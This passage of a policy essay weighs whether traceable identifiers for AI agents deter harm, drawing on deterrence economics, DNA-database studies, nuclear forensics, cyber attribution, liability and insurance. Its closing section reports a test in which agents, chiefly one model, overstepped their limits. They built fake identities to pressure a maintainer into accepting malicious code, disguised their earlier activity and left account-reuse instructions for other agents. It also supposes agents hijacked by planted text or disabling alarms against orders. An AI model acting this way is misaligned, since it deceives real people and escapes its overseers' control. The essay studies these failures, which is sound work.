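where $p$ is the probability of conviction, $Y$ is the gain from the offence, $f$ is the punishment expressed in money, and $U$ is how much the person values each outcome. For somebody who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this simplifies to $Y - pf$. If $Y$ counts only what the person gains over their next-best option, the law deters them when

$$p \times f > Y$$

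In this simple case, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the expected penalty unchanged, so a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly. But Becker noted that many judges believed the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment. In his model, that holds only if offenders like risk.

### Raising the chance of getting caught from 5% to 50%

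Suppose that agent identifiers raise the chance of catching an offender from 5% to 50%. The expected penalty rises tenfold, from a twentieth of the full penalty to half of it. This changes the decision only for people whose gain lies between those two amounts. Anyone who stood to gain less was already staying away, and anyone who stands to gain more will still go ahead. The figures in this table are invented:

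| Actor | Gain | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty at 5% | Expected penalty at 50% | Effect of better tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | $20,000 a year | $2 million, if an incident happens | $10,000 | $100,000 | Starts monitoring its agents |
| Fraudster | $100,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 | Gives up the scheme |
| State intelligence service | $10 million | $1 million | $50,000 | $500,000 | None |
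| Person who wants mass death | No price | Close to nothing | Close to nothing | Close to nothing | None |

The firm saves $20,000 by leaving its agents unmonitored. It doesn't intend any harm, and its carelessness has an assumed 10% chance each year of causing a serious incident, so its expected penalty is a tenth of a deliberate offender's. The state service faces embarrassment, expelled diplomats and charges against officers who will never stand trial. Even if exposure were certain, it would lose $1 million and gain information it values at $10 million. The would-be mass murderer may expect to die in the attack, in which case later punishment is no deterrent.

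An identifier can give police an offender's name, but they still have to reach the person. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research on crime, describes the probability of punishment as the product of the probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sentence, each conditional on the one before. If the fraudster lives in a country that hands over only 4% of identified suspects, better tracing raises the chance of arrest from 0.2% to 2%. The expected penalty is then at most $10,000, so the fraud is still profitable.

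### What criminologists have found

Daniel Nagin, who studies crime policy at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. Two careful US studies found no convincing fall in offending when young people reach the age at which adult courts can try them, even though penalties rise sharply at that age. By contrast, in an experiment with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay.

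These results favour tracing over harsher sentences, but police can raise the risk of capture either by catching more people after the offence or by patrolling visibly so that the offence never happens. Nagin attributes most of the deterrent effect to patrols and finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. An agent that steals data is more like a fraudster than a street robber, because a visible patrol would not have stopped it.

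Anker, Doleac and Landersø's *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* examined a 2005 Danish reform that let police take DNA from anyone charged with a fairly serious offence. Within months, the share of charged offenders who entered the database rose from 4% to almost 40%, so the researchers could compare people charged before the reform with similar people charged after it. Registration reduced reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

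Better detection complicates such a study, because police link more offences to known people even if crime stays the same. Anker and colleagues avoided this problem by using the roughly four weeks a laboratory needs to process a sample. A charge filed very soon after an offence can't have come from a database match, so a fall in these charges reflects deterrence alone. They estimate that over three years, each 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7%.

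A DNA database is probably the closest parallel to a register of agent owners, since both connect a trace to a name after the event. Offenders also know they are in the database, which is an advantage. But the people in the Danish study had already faced charges, the police could arrest them, and they couldn't change their DNA. Jennifer Doleac, one of the study's three researchers, found smaller effects in an earlier study of seven US states. Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?* reports that registered violent offenders in those states were 17% less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders 6% less likely.

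The Danish estimate also comes from a rise in detection of only 3 to 4 percentage points. If it held for a tenfold rise, from 5% to 50%, crime would fall to $10^{-2.7}$, or about 0.2%, of its former level, which is too large a drop to expect from an identity scheme.

In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. They object that most studies isolate the certainty of punishment, although every punishment also has some severity and speed, and the effect of each depends on the others. If they are right, we can infer little from evidence on arrests in Denmark about a scheme that identifies people reliably but seldom punishes them.

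Identifiers may mainly save investigators time, so it matters whether faster punishment deters, which researchers dispute. A 2024 review from the research company NSI ranks speed second in importance, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks theory gives no clear prediction about speed, except for fines, and that researchers have studied it far less because it is hard to measure. Finishing an investigation a week sooner may help the victim without deterring later attackers.

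### Limits when the harm is catastrophic

With ordinary crime, partial deterrence is worth having. If the threat of tracing stops 90% of frauds, victims lose roughly a tenth as much. Now suppose that 20 people are independently considering an attack that would kill millions, and that the same threat has a 90% chance of stopping each of them. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

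If the threat is 99% effective, this probability falls to about 18%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves a serious chance of an attack that no later penalty could reverse.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because penalties have a ceiling and catastrophic harm can far exceed it. To make a company take full account of a possible $100 billion harm, a government that catches half of all offenders would need a penalty of $200 billion. If it catches 5%, it would need $2 trillion. Nearly every company would go bankrupt before paying either sum. For a person, the harshest penalty is life in prison or death, whether they kill ten people or ten million. Nagin's review suggests that harsher penalties add little deterrence even well below that ceiling, since adding years to a long sentence has little or no effect on crime.

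Would-be offenders also need some idea of their odds of being caught. Mears and Stafford point out that people learn from getting away with offences, and from seeing others get away with them, as well as from punishment. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn the odds this way. A person planning one would have to judge from smaller cases, such as how often investigators trace agents that steal data or send fraudulent messages. Routinely tracing the agents behind small incidents might therefore deter more than a special investigative unit that waits for a large one.

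All of this concerns people and organisations, and whether a penalty could influence an agent itself is a separate question.

### Moving to means that nobody can trace

The fraudster in the example could also evade tracing by buying a stolen identity. Suppose the identity costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of getting caught back to 5%. The scheme then brings in $100,000, less an expected penalty of $25,000 and the price of the identity, leaving $74,000. Better tracing deters this fraudster only if evading it costs more than $75,000.

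The fraudster could also avoid being traced by running an open-weight model on a private machine. That model may be less capable, which lowers the gain. If it cut the fraudster's takings to $60,000, the scheme would still be worth about $35,000 before the cost of the machine. Similar evasion is already common. Criminals run agents on stolen API keys, and Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned its first.

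Evidence from policing suggests that displacement is often smaller than people fear. In a randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police doubled patrols at high-crime locations, and crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. A review of nine evaluations of this approach found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets, and in some studies crime fell there too. Many offenders apparently take an opportunity when they see one but don't look for another when it disappears.

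Requiring verified identification probably deters some impulsive misuse of agents. A person who turns to a hosted model for help with a fraud on impulse may give up if the service requires it. Somebody planning mass murder has months to find an alternative, and can download a model at home. The people a catastrophe policy most needs to stop are therefore likely to be the ones who most often switch to another model.

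If stricter tracing sends careful attackers to private models, it fails to deter them, and providers also lose the early warning they get from hosted accounts.

### Nuclear forensics

Governments have tried before to deter anonymous attacks by making them traceable. Nuclear forensics is the analysis of radioactive material, seized from smugglers or left by an explosion, to determine where it came from. One aim is to deter states from secretly giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* traces this idea in US policy to a 2018 strategy that tied forensics directly to deterrence.

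The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) explains that traceability deters an attack only if the culprit can be identified in time and knows that they will be. It calls a strong forensics programme important for deterring unclaimed attacks, much as the nuclear arsenal deters open ones, but found the US programme short of resources in most areas. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) had warned that the prospects for deterring attacks through attribution were uncertain, even though the United States needed the best attribution it could develop.

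The political scientists Lieber and Press are more confident, for reasons that have little to do with forensics. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* reports that they studied more than 18,000 terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008. Investigators had identified the group behind 97% of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* explains that investigators used phone intercepts, informants, tips from allies and routine detective work. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors, and Pakistan was the only state sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Lieber and Press conclude that a leader who gave terrorists a bomb could not expect to stay anonymous, and so would be as reluctant to do it as to attack directly.

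Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument persuasive but notes that researchers could name the attacker in only 40% to 45% of all the attacks. Leah also notes that the argument assumes a state supplied the material, when an individual such as the renegade nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan could have done so. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raises a related objection in the title of *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013).

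The 97% figure measures how often investigators identified attackers, and every attack in the database took place anyway. It supports the claim that a sponsor would be found, but doesn't show that fear of being found has ever stopped one. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon, but that could be because deterrence works, because a bomb is hard to get, or because no state is willing to give one away.

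AI agents also lack the small number of possible sources that does the most to make nuclear attribution easy. Leah contrasts nuclear material with the equipment for a conventional attack, which a group can get from many sources. Agents are much closer to conventional weapons in this respect, and a copied model file carries no trace of the machine it came from.

### Public attribution of state cyberattacks

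Cyberattacks are frequent, so they provide more cases. Since 2014, the United States has publicly charged hackers who work for other states. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) lists defendants from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Few of the defendants are likely to face trial, because their countries have no extradition treaty with the United States.

*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) calls these "bare" indictments and argues that they still deter attacks, through informal sanctions and states' concern for their status. The mechanism is plausible. Nagin also thinks that disapproval from family and friends, and lost social standing, may weigh more with an offender than the formal sentence. A charged hacker might lose the chance to travel or work abroad, though colleagues at home might admire the hacker for being indicted.

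The behaviour of the accused states shows little sign of this effect. TechTarget cites a 2019 report by the security company CrowdStrike, which saw no decline in the activity of several state groups after their members were indicted, including Fancy Bear, a Russian group involved in interference in the 2016 US election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* judges that a separate indictment, over attacks that included one on Ukraine's electric grid in 2016, is unlikely to change how Russia operates in cyberspace. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) points to later Iranian attacks on US elections, the Chinese operation known as Volt Typhoon and Russian ransomware. It quotes the security expert James Lewis, who says that attackers know they will face no response even when they have been identified.

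Continuing attacks don't prove that attribution deterred nobody, because there is no way to count the attacks it prevented. Governments also publish attributions for other reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* describes an effort to establish rules of conduct among like-minded states, and accepts that some states don't mind exposure or may even see an advantage in it. ORF America (2023) concludes that success has no absolute measure, since it depends on what a government hoped to achieve. Attribution still has a poor record as a deterrent. The standard model explains this because a better trace raises $p$, but the expected penalty stays small when $f$ is small.

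### Suppliers, intermediaries and preparatory steps

Deterrence is most likely to work on people who don't want a catastrophe but might help cause one. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* reports research that found cyber sanctions most effective against enablers, such as hosting companies, technology suppliers, private contractors and services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency. These businesses have more to lose than the hackers because they depend on the legitimate economy. Cutting them off can also disrupt an operation faster than pursuing the hackers.

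Suppose a laboratory supplier can skip a $500 identity check on an unusual order. It believes that one such order in a thousand is dangerous, and it would lose $5 million if investigators traced a dangerous order back to it. At a 5% chance of tracing, skipping the check has an expected cost of $250, which is less than the cost of the check itself. At 50%, the expected cost is $2,500, which makes the check worth doing. Traceability can therefore stop a dangerous order even if the buyer cannot be deterred, because it gives the supplier a reason to check.

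The check can also affect the buyer. A request for verified identification comes before the offence, so it resembles a patrol more than an investigation, and Nagin found better evidence for patrols. Suppose that an attack requires six purchases or new accounts, each with a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The chance of exposure before the attack is

$$1 - 0.9^{6} \approx 0.47$$

Someone who is prepared to die may still be deterred by a nearly even chance of failing. If they go ahead and the police catch them while they are making purchases for the attack, the arrest prevents it even though the threat of arrest did not deter them. Traceability helps much less against an attack that needs no purchases, such as an intrusion carried out by an agent running on a machine the attacker already owns.

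Negligent operators are the other promising group to deter, because they usually have assets, a reputation and no wish to hide. But a penalty can influence them only if they recognise the risk. The leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI hadn't understood what the agents' message board meant, so a larger penalty might not have led them to stop the test.

Researchers could measure the effect on operators by copying the design of the Danish study. If a government introduced owner verification in stages, researchers could compare firms that had to register early with similar firms that registered later. They would need to count all incidents that victims reported, including untraced ones, because better tracing would otherwise make registered firms look more dangerous.

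## Liability and insurance

Negligent operators are among the people tracing is most likely to influence, and they are usually sued rather than prosecuted. If an agent takes a dealer's customer file and nobody can establish who ran the agent, the dealer has no operator to sue. An insurer needs a policyholder whose risks it can assess and a record of past losses on which to base its prices. Advocates of traceable identity can therefore argue that liability and insurance both depend on it and would make operators more careful.

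### Why a lawsuit needs a legal person

The agent itself can't be the defendant. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that under current law an AI system is property, so it has no rights or duties and can't be held liable.

He et al., who built the Chinese identity system, compare four ways of holding agents accountable: observing what they do, giving them public reputations, having developers block harmful actions in advance, and having an authority trace harmful actions to a specific legal person. They argue that only the last carries legal force. Even perfect observation of an anonymous agent doesn't identify a defendant, a ruined reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and no preventive system catches everything.

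They limit this claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract. For these actions they set a high standard, because the trace must identify one specific person, not just a probable match. Civil courts are often less strict. In common-law countries a claimant generally has to show only that something is more likely than not, so a judge who is 61% sure that a defendant ran the agent can rule that the defendant did.

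He and colleagues add that the trace can end at a definite person who is not the responsible one, a "straw principal", such as somebody paid to lend their name to other people's agents. This is an even bigger problem for a victim seeking money than for the police, since somebody who lends their name for a small fee is unlikely to be able to pay damages.

Identifying the person behind an agent answers only the first of a court's questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists others, including whether that person had authority for the act, who is liable, and for how much. If planted text diverted Dana's sub-agent, the court would know from her name whom to summon, but only the logs could help it decide whether she had been careless.

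### Rules that need no operator's name

The law can also assign liability to someone who is easier to find. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes this for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of the model would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Victims couldn't sue anyone else, and the law would cap the developer's total liability. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost, especially as agents need less direction from operators.

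Nuclear power is the model for this. The Paris Convention, an international treaty, makes a nuclear plant's operator solely liable for an accident. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect, because insurance that the licensed operator must arrange pays the claim even if victims sue a supplier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), private insurance under the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million, the national government €500 million and other member states €300 million.

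This works without tracing because a reactor stays in one place and has a licence holder whom regulators approved before it started. The licence settles in advance who will pay. Developers of advanced models are also few and easy to find, but a victim would still have to prove whose model the agent used. Hugging Face could not do this in its first disclosure. A reliable label identifying the provider would have been enough, even without naming the customer.

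The nuclear approach works poorly for open-weight models. A developer can't supervise people who download its model and remove the safeguards, and if it had to pay for any harm they caused, it might stop releasing models. Exclusive liability also means that only the developer pays, so an operator like Dana has no financial reason to watch her agents. That may be acceptable for catastrophes, which she could never pay for anyway, but it would be a bad rule for everyday accidents that a sensible operator can prevent.

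A compensation fund requires even less identification. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund could pay anyone who proved that an AI agent had caused their loss. But if 20 providers contribute equally and one provider's agents cause a $10 million loss, that provider pays only $500,000, so it has little reason to improve. To restore the incentive, the fund would have to recover its money from whoever was responsible, which requires tracing.

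### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless.

If a product's manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets a victim claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the victim can't identify any liable business in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within one month. Distributors therefore have a reason to keep good records, even though no public label on the product names everyone in the supply chain. Legislators could adapt this rule to AI agents by making a provider liable for harm done by any customer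 it can't identify.

Victims also get more time to claim, because the three-year limit starts only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. However, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally, so a business like the dealer or Hugging Face couldn't claim for stolen files. The directive also doesn't make Dana liable merely for using somebody else's agent, and it exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. A model that follows a criminal's instructions may not be defective.

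The directive is more useful when an attack exploits a security defect in another product. If an agent exploits such a defect to shut down a medical device and a patient is injured, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation even though a third party contributed to the harm. The patient can recover the money even if no one finds the attacker.

### When the defendant can't pay

Knowing who is liable is of limited use if that person has too little money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose an operator worth $1 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But a court can take no more than $1 million from the operator, whose expected liability in dollars is

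$$0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the operator only $500, so the operator has no financial reason to buy it. Better tracing wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the court identifies the operator every time. After the disaster, the victims would recover one cent for every $100 they lost.

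The same problem affects large companies once the harm is big enough. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay in the magazine Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and any further harm would make no difference to the company's finances.

Some scholars have considered making the agent itself a legal person that victims could sue. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might then win judgments against agents with no assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, but notes that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials. Owners of "phoenix companies" do something similar when they abandon one company's debts and start another.

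Compulsory insurance, which Trout recommends for developers, would be a better answer. If the operator in the example had to carry $100 million of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be $100,000 a year. The safeguard would reduce that payout by $50,000. If the insurer passed the saving on through a lower premium, the operator would gain by spending $40,000 on the safeguard. Trout also thinks the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, and a premium would make them pay for those risks now.

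The cover would still pay for only 1% of a $10 billion loss, so its main value would be in prevention. Requiring it would also make identity matter earlier, because the requirement works only if somebody checks for valid cover before the agent starts, whereas a court can look for a defendant after the harm.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for uninsurable catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals the same kind of danger, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have occurred. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make companies expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

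A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how large the awards could be. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year ($q$) of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion ($L$), and a 1 in 100 chance ($r$) of a smaller, related incident. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. To charge the developer that much on average, a court would have to set punitive damages for each smaller incident, in dollars, at

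$$\frac{qL}{r} = \frac{0.0001 \times 10^{12}}{0.01} = 10^{10}$$

or $10 billion. If investigators could trace only half of the smaller incidents to the developer, the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil's proposal therefore depends on tracing, but of small incidents, whose victims and defendants are still there to go to court.

US law would have to change first. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Weil would replace the negligence requirement with strict liability, which already applies to blasting with dynamite. The limits on punitive damages are harder to remove, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the smaller incident did $5 million of damage, a punitive award of $10 billion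 would be 2,000 times that amount.

The size of the award would also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If experts' estimates of that probability differed by a factor of ten, the awards based on them would too.

Weil accepts that companies might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. But in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he acknowledges that liability works badly for dangers that are unlikely to be preceded by any warning. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would never lead to the lawsuit his method relies on.

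A $10 billion damages award would bankrupt many companies. To address this, Weil proposes, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The legal scholars and policy researchers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives lawsuits the leading role. His argument is strongest for wealthy developers that cause repeated small incidents. It is weak for someone with few assets who runs an open-weight model at home, even if investigators can trace them.

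### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Trout and Weil both rely on insurance that is hard to buy. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for potential lawsuits. Late that year, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concluded that policy limits and exclusions left the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

The insurance market had grown by October 2026, but it was still far too small to cover a catastrophe. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, says that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

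Most existing insurance cover for AI is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. Insurers are starting to remove this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Its parent company, Verisk, is considering another exclusion for AI agents. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, proof that an AI agent was involved could be enough to defeat a claim, no matter who ran the agent.

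Other insurers are keeping or adding cover for AI-related losses. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that QBE told Reuters its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from 1 January 2027, Cowbell plans to sell cover to small US businesses for agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data. The broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

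Victims can often claim on their own insurance without identifying the attacker. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access regardless of who or what was responsible. But insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, so a victim with such an exclusion could be better off if nobody identified the attacker. Insurers and victims could dispute a public claim like Anthropic's, which linked GTG-1002 to the Chinese state but was published without its evidence.

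An operator's liability policy, by contrast, generally pays only if somebody alleges that the operator did something wrong. The victim has to argue that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the incident, and showing that an agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough.

Insurers may also have to decide whether thousands of actions by agents are one event or many. Suppose a swarm causes 40 losses of $200,000 each, for a total of $8 million, and the policy pays up to $5 million per event after the policyholder covers the first $250,000. The insurer pays $5 million if the losses count as one event, but nothing if they count as 40, because each loss is below $250,000. Records linking the agents to one parent could therefore determine the payout, even if they didn't contain anybody's name.

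### What insurers need to know about agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask about a company's safeguards, management and understanding of AI before covering its agents. It also recommends that they require performance tests and simulated attacks, and work with model providers to track how much customers use their agents. Its authors include staff of several insurers and brokers, and the lead author's employer maintains a standard that insurers could adopt, so the report has a commercial interest behind it.

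None of this requires a publicly visible name. The insurer knows its policyholder from the contract, but it needs evidence that the policyholder's agent caused a particular loss. It may also need to know which model failed. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses caused by a provider's failure, but warn that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without suitable logs.

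*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that insurers price each monitored task separately. The insurer would record the type of customer and task, the value at stake, and the estimated probability and severity of a loss. If a purchasing task had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss would be $5. A human check that halved the risk would be worth buying if it cost less than $2.50.

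Insurers have few past claims to learn from. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and an anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's for aviation. Insurers can estimate how often a type of agent causes losses without knowing the operators' names. To charge a careless operator more, however, an insurer has to recognise that operator when it returns with new agents or a new company. A pseudonym shared among insurers could make this possible. But Trout and colleagues expect old loss data to lose value quickly because agents change so fast, so they prefer frequent testing.

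They also accept that insurers will always struggle to control criminal misuse, and that private insurance can't cover catastrophes that cost much more than the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments would have to pay for most of the loss above that level.

### Which level of identity, and when

Courts and insurers need different information at different times:

| Purpose | Identity needed | When |
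|---|---|---|
| Payment from a compensation fund | Proof that an AI agent caused the loss | When the victim claims |
| Lawsuit against a developer or provider | The model or provider | Before the victim sues |
| Lawsuit against an operator | A legal person, whom a court can identify from an openable pseudonym | After the harm, but in time to sue |
| Sale of an insurance policy | The policyholder's name, visible to the insurer | Before cover starts |
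| Decision on an insurance claim | The agents involved, and any common parent or model | After the loss |
| Compulsory insurance | Proof of valid cover, which needn't show a name | Before a service admits the agent |

An openable pseudonym is enough for most lawsuits against operators, provided that the records behind it survive. Under the EU directive, an injured person may have three years to sue after learning who is liable. If a provider deletes its logs after 72 hours, that person could know whom to sue but have no evidence of what the agent did.

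## Misuse, misalignment and whom an identifier constrains

Prosecution, lawsuits and insurance premiums put pressure on people and companies, but that pressure changes what an agent does only if they control the agent. How much an identifier helps therefore depends on whether the operator means well and whether the agent does what the operator wants.

### Four cases

Suppose an agent can control the pumps at a water company's 40 treatment plants. In an accident, a well-meaning engineer enters the wrong pressure limit and the agent applies it at every plant. In misuse, an extortionist's agent follows an order to stop the pumps. In misalignment, the engineer asks the agent to cut electricity costs, and it disables alarms that limit the savings, although she told it to leave the alarms alone. Misuse can also do more harm than the user ordered. The extortionist tells the agent to stop one plant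 until the company pays, and it stops all 40.

| Case | Before the harm | During the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: well-meaning operator, obedient agent | Gives the operator a reason to check her instructions | Lets victims reach someone who wants to stop the agent and can | Shows who should pay and whose procedures need fixing |
| Misuse: malicious operator, obedient agent | May deter the operator, unless a false or stolen identity is easy to get | Helps services and the provider block the agent; contacting the operator is useless | May lead police to the operator, or to the person whose identity the operator used |
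| Misalignment: well-meaning operator, disobedient agent | Gives the operator a reason to supervise, but doesn't change the agent's goals | Lets victims reach an operator who wants to stop the agent but may have lost control of it | Leads to somebody who didn't intend the harm |
| Misuse that gets out of hand: malicious operator, disobedient agent | May deter the operator, as in ordinary misuse | Helps services block the agent; the operator can't ask for help without confessing | May lead to somebody who intended only part of the harm |

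If a stranger hijacks an agent with planted text, this counts as misalignment from the operator's point of view, because the agent has stopped following her instructions. But the stranger intended the harm, and the identifier leads to the operator instead.

Victims usually can't tell whether someone misused an agent or the agent acted on its own. Suppose forty plants stop, and the identifier leads to a man who says his agent did it against his orders. He may be telling the truth. Checking his story requires the instructions he gave and the agent's record of its work, which the provider may have deleted. As more agents misbehave on their own, this excuse will become more believable, so a name without those records will be less useful to a prosecutor.

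### The argument that identifiers work only against misuse

The threat of being traced can deter a person from misusing an agent, because the person who gains from the misuse also bears the penalty. If the agent itself is misaligned, the operator bears the penalty while the agent gets closer to whatever it is pursuing. Better tracing then raises the operator's expected penalty, but it doesn't deter the agent unless its training happens to make it give weight to the operator's interests.

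A misaligned agent may also have valid credentials. The water company registered its agent, so the agent passes every identity check before disabling the alarms. A certificate about the agent's conduct could add some assurance, but Chan and colleagues warn that it may be hard to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. They also cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

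An agent whose credentials stop working may be able to get others. It could steal another agent's identifier, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It could also invent a person and open an account in that person's name, as agents did in a British government test in July 2026.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, challenged AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved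 its model Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

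One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. Anyone who looked up one of these accounts would have mistaken several agents for one user.

AISI hadn't told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended limits. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

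It is less clear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for reasons that didn't hold up, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An agent that goes ahead after giving that answer might also go ahead after acknowledging that its operator would be fined, although the researchers didn't report testing this. AISI (2026) now treats alignment failures as a contributing cause of the incident, alongside weaknesses in its own security.

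The figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs, 21% of its total, but these may not be independent, because later agents could build on what earlier ones had left. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. If they misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no incident in 44 independent runs ($0.95^{44} \approx 0.10$). The models do seem to differ, however. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the GitHub run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

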